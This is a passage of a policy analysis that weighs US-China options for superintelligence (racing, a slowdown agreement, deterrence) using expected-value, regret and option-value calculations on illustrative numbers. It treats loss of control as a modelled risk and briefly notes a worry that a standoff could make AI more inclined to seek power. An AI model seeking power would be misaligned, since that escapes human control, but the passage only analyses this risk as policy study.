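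The matrix helps explain why people with different assumptions talk past each other. It is less helpful in the top left box, where a crash program and a restraint agreement are both possible responses. To choose between them, an official needs to know how likely loss of control is, and none of the three questions covers that. Sullivan and Feldman discuss this danger in several of their worlds. They also suggest that if superintelligence comes within reach, the first question could be replaced by one about whether it will be beneficial or dangerous.

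*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether to race depends on the size of the lead. It uses the example of a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. The argument holds even for someone who doesn't fear losing control of superintelligence. Without that danger, the value of racing in the illustrative example equals the chance of winning. The slowdown is worth 0.64, so a government should race only if its chance of winning is above 64%.

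Goldstein and Salib allow for what they call momentum, where each step ahead is worth more than the last. A clear leader then has good reason to press on, although two equal rivals still gain little from their first steps. Goldstein and Salib wrote just after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the two countries look nearly level. A US lead of six or seven months weakens their case against racing for the United States but strengthens it for China. If China has a 20% chance of winning and values the outcomes as the United States does, racing is worth only 0.02 to it, while the slowdown is still worth 0.558. The United States might therefore be able to ask for a lot in return for slowing down, if China believes it is behind.

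Some disagreements are about whether a lead brings stability. Fearon argues that brilliant ideas take time to put into practice, which reduces the value of coming first. Rendall and colleagues support this point by citing *The AGI moment*, a 2026 chapter by the defense analyst Paul Scharre. According to Alnajar's review, Hal Brands, who edited the book containing that chapter, concludes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". An official who agreed with Brands would assign a higher risk of war to every path that gave up the American lead.

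Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the clearest verdict. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, that cooperation is "robustly promising", and that deterrence is too uncertain to recommend or reject. They rank the outcomes instead of relying on estimates, so their conclusion does not depend on a particular percentage. But they explicitly leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is. Their verdict therefore gives a government good reason to seek an agreement, but less help if China has turned down its offer.

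The values in the illustrative example depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If loss of control is worth −10 instead of −1, the value of racing falls to −0.82, while the slowdown is still worth 0.11. The severity of a disaster also affects whether states race in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but not in Tan's. Tan contrasts his result with a nuclear standoff, where a state would need a larger gain to strike first if war were more destructive.

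The ranking may also change over time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), separates four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. A threat that is too vague to deter anyone in the first phase might become believable in the second, so officials should expect to rank the paths again as the phase changes.

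### Rules other than expected value

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and many of these are little more than guesses. Some people prefer decision rules that need fewer probabilities.

One such rule is to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, it is useless here, since all three paths can end in loss of control. A practical version is to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible, but then people have to agree on which outcome is worst:

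| Chance of | Racing | Slowdown | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Loss of control or war | 15% | 5% | 19% |
| A Chinese win | 17% | 19% | 8% |

A cautious official should choose the slowdown if they most fear losing control of superintelligence, and deterrence if they most fear Chinese rule.

Another approach is to look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well in many possible situations without anyone having to say how likely each is. A common version minimizes regret, which is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same situation. Here are five situations, each of which changes at most one number in the example:

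| Situation | Racing | Slowdown | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.530 | 0.558 | 0.488 |
| Risk of war is 3% | 0.530 | 0.558 | 0.580 |
| Racing's risk of losing control is 7% | 0.674 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Racing's risk of losing control is 30% | 0.260 | 0.558 | 0.367 |
| Cheating succeeds half the time | 0.530 | 0.330 | 0.488 |

With only the first three situations, racing has the smallest maximum regret, 0.05. Adding the fourth raises racing's maximum regret to 0.298, and the slowdown becomes the best choice at 0.116. Adding the fifth makes deterrence the best choice at 0.192, narrowly ahead of the slowdown at 0.200. The rule doesn't use probabilities, but whoever chooses the situations can determine the result.

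Sullivan and Feldman's rule is less mechanical. Officials would test each policy against the world they consider most likely, then look for ways to limit the harm in the worst worlds, even if those seem improbable. The rule favors policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. It does not need exact probabilities, but officials still have to judge which world is most likely.

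A government can also try to keep its options open until it knows more. Suppose racing's chance of losing control is equally likely to be 7% or 23%. The average is 15%, so racing is still worth 0.53 and the slowdown 0.558. If the government could learn the true figure before choosing, it would race at 7%, for 0.674, and slow down at 23%, for 0.558. On average it would get 0.616, which is 0.058 more than it would get by choosing the slowdown without the information. That gain is about twice the 0.028 difference between the slowdown and racing.

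Whether a government can wait for such information depends on which choices it can undo. Martin and colleagues think Cooperative Development can easily turn into either of the other strategies. They consider racing (Strategic Advantage) very hard to reverse, because an arms race is difficult to calm down and rivals no longer trust an offer of restraint. They think a moratorium could give way to Cooperative Development, though with the risk of an overhang, but would be hard to turn into Strategic Advantage.

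Keeping options open therefore favors a short or gradual slowdown over a halt lasting decades. It does not justify delaying a decision indefinitely, because a government that waits may end up racing by default if its companies push ahead, or lose the chance to lead if its rival catches up.

### Combining threats with an agreement

The threat of sabotage could strengthen a slowdown that both sides have accepted if it makes cheating less tempting. If the threat cuts the chance of successful cheating from 20% to 8% and adds a 2% risk of war, the slowdown's value rises from 0.558 to 0.622, which is higher than the value of any of the three separate paths in the original example. The threat remains worthwhile until the risk of war reaches about 7%.

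Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another way deterrence and cooperation could complement each other. Deterrence may give researchers and diplomats more years, and cooperation may help them achieve more in each year. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rivals working separately have a 5% chance each year of solving the main safety problems, that cooperation raises this to 10%, and that deterrence extends the time available from three years to six. The chance of solving the problems in time is then 14% with neither, 27% with either one alone and 47% with both.

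But threats can damage cooperation. If they made the two governments so hostile that the yearly chance of success fell to 4%, the chance over six years would be only 22%, lower than the chance over three years of cooperation without threats. Mazarr expects threats of disruption to encourage secrecy, arms racing and instability in a crisis. Secrecy would be especially harmful because an agreement depends on each side knowing where the other's chips are.

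Inspectors need a complete register of data centers, but that register is also a list of targets, so a government that expects sabotage will hesitate to hand it over. Threats might do the least damage if both sides wrote them into the agreement as the penalty for a specific violation, as in MIRI's draft. A government that kept the agreement would then have little reason to fear an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that a long standoff might make AI more inclined to seek power, because each country would want to train systems that could watch its rival and prevail over it. They are unsure how much a standoff would add to this risk, because governments would want AI that favors their own side even without one.

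### Preparing for a deal while keeping a lead

The US government can prepare for an agreement while American companies continue to develop AI. It can pay for verification equipment, track chips, protect American models from theft and keep talking to Beijing. Several of these steps would be useful even without a deal.

How much preparation for a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the American lead. Suppose the United States races if talks fail, but pursuing them has lowered its chance of winning from 80% to 79%. Trying for a slowdown is then better than racing from the start if the talks have at least a 23% chance of success. If pursuing them lowers the chance of winning to 75%, the talks need at least a 60% chance of success. An official who thinks an agreement is unlikely should therefore still support preparations that barely reduce the lead, but could reasonably oppose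 a long American pause meant to show good faith.

The US aims of keeping its lead and negotiating a slowdown can conflict. A large US lead gives China a reason to accept terms, but the chip controls that protect the lead may convince Beijing that the talks are meant to keep it behind. China could also use talks to gain time while it builds its own chips. Each government would be sensible to suspect the other of stalling, because a state that was stalling would do many of the same things as one that wanted a deal.

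CNAS recommends a mixture of this kind. The United States would open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. It would also keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, hold an exercise on when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal the technology if China developed AGI first. Each measure is a reasonable precaution by itself, but together they could alarm Beijing, which might see the talks as cover for the rest. Telling China in advance what would provoke intervention could reduce that danger, though it would also show China how far it could go without provoking it.

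### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims instead to get through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster, whoever develops it first. It draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. With a more resilient AI industry and defenses against new weapons, the United States would have less to fear from an attack on its AI or from a rival's breakthrough.

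In the illustrative example, better defenses might raise the value of a Chinese win from 0 to 0.4, because China could do less with its victory. Racing would then be worth 0.598, the slowdown 0.634 and deterrence 0.519. Every path improves and the order stays the same, so an official can support better defenses without first deciding which path is best, which is useful when the other inputs are so uncertain.

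Resilience could even help a country that comes second. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents with advanced AI to become a normal part of life and argues that countries should care about the benefits that remain after subtracting the damage. Suppose the first country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents, while a more careful country starts three years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. Their totals are equal 12 years after the first country starts, and the second country is ahead from then on. Jackson applies this argument to futures between abundance and catastrophe. Resilience does not help a country whose rival has used the three-year lead to dominate it, or one that has lost control of its AI.

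Rideout does not try to slow development, so its effect on the risk of losing control is limited. In the example, a government that races with excellent defenses still has a 15% chance of losing control. Resilience would also weaken a deterrence scheme that relies on data centers staying vulnerable, but it could make an agreement safer to sign, since a country with good defenses has less to fear from a cheater. However, Mazarr's version includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and inspectors under a slowdown would be looking for hidden computers. Thick walls and backup power at declared sites would cause inspectors much less trouble.
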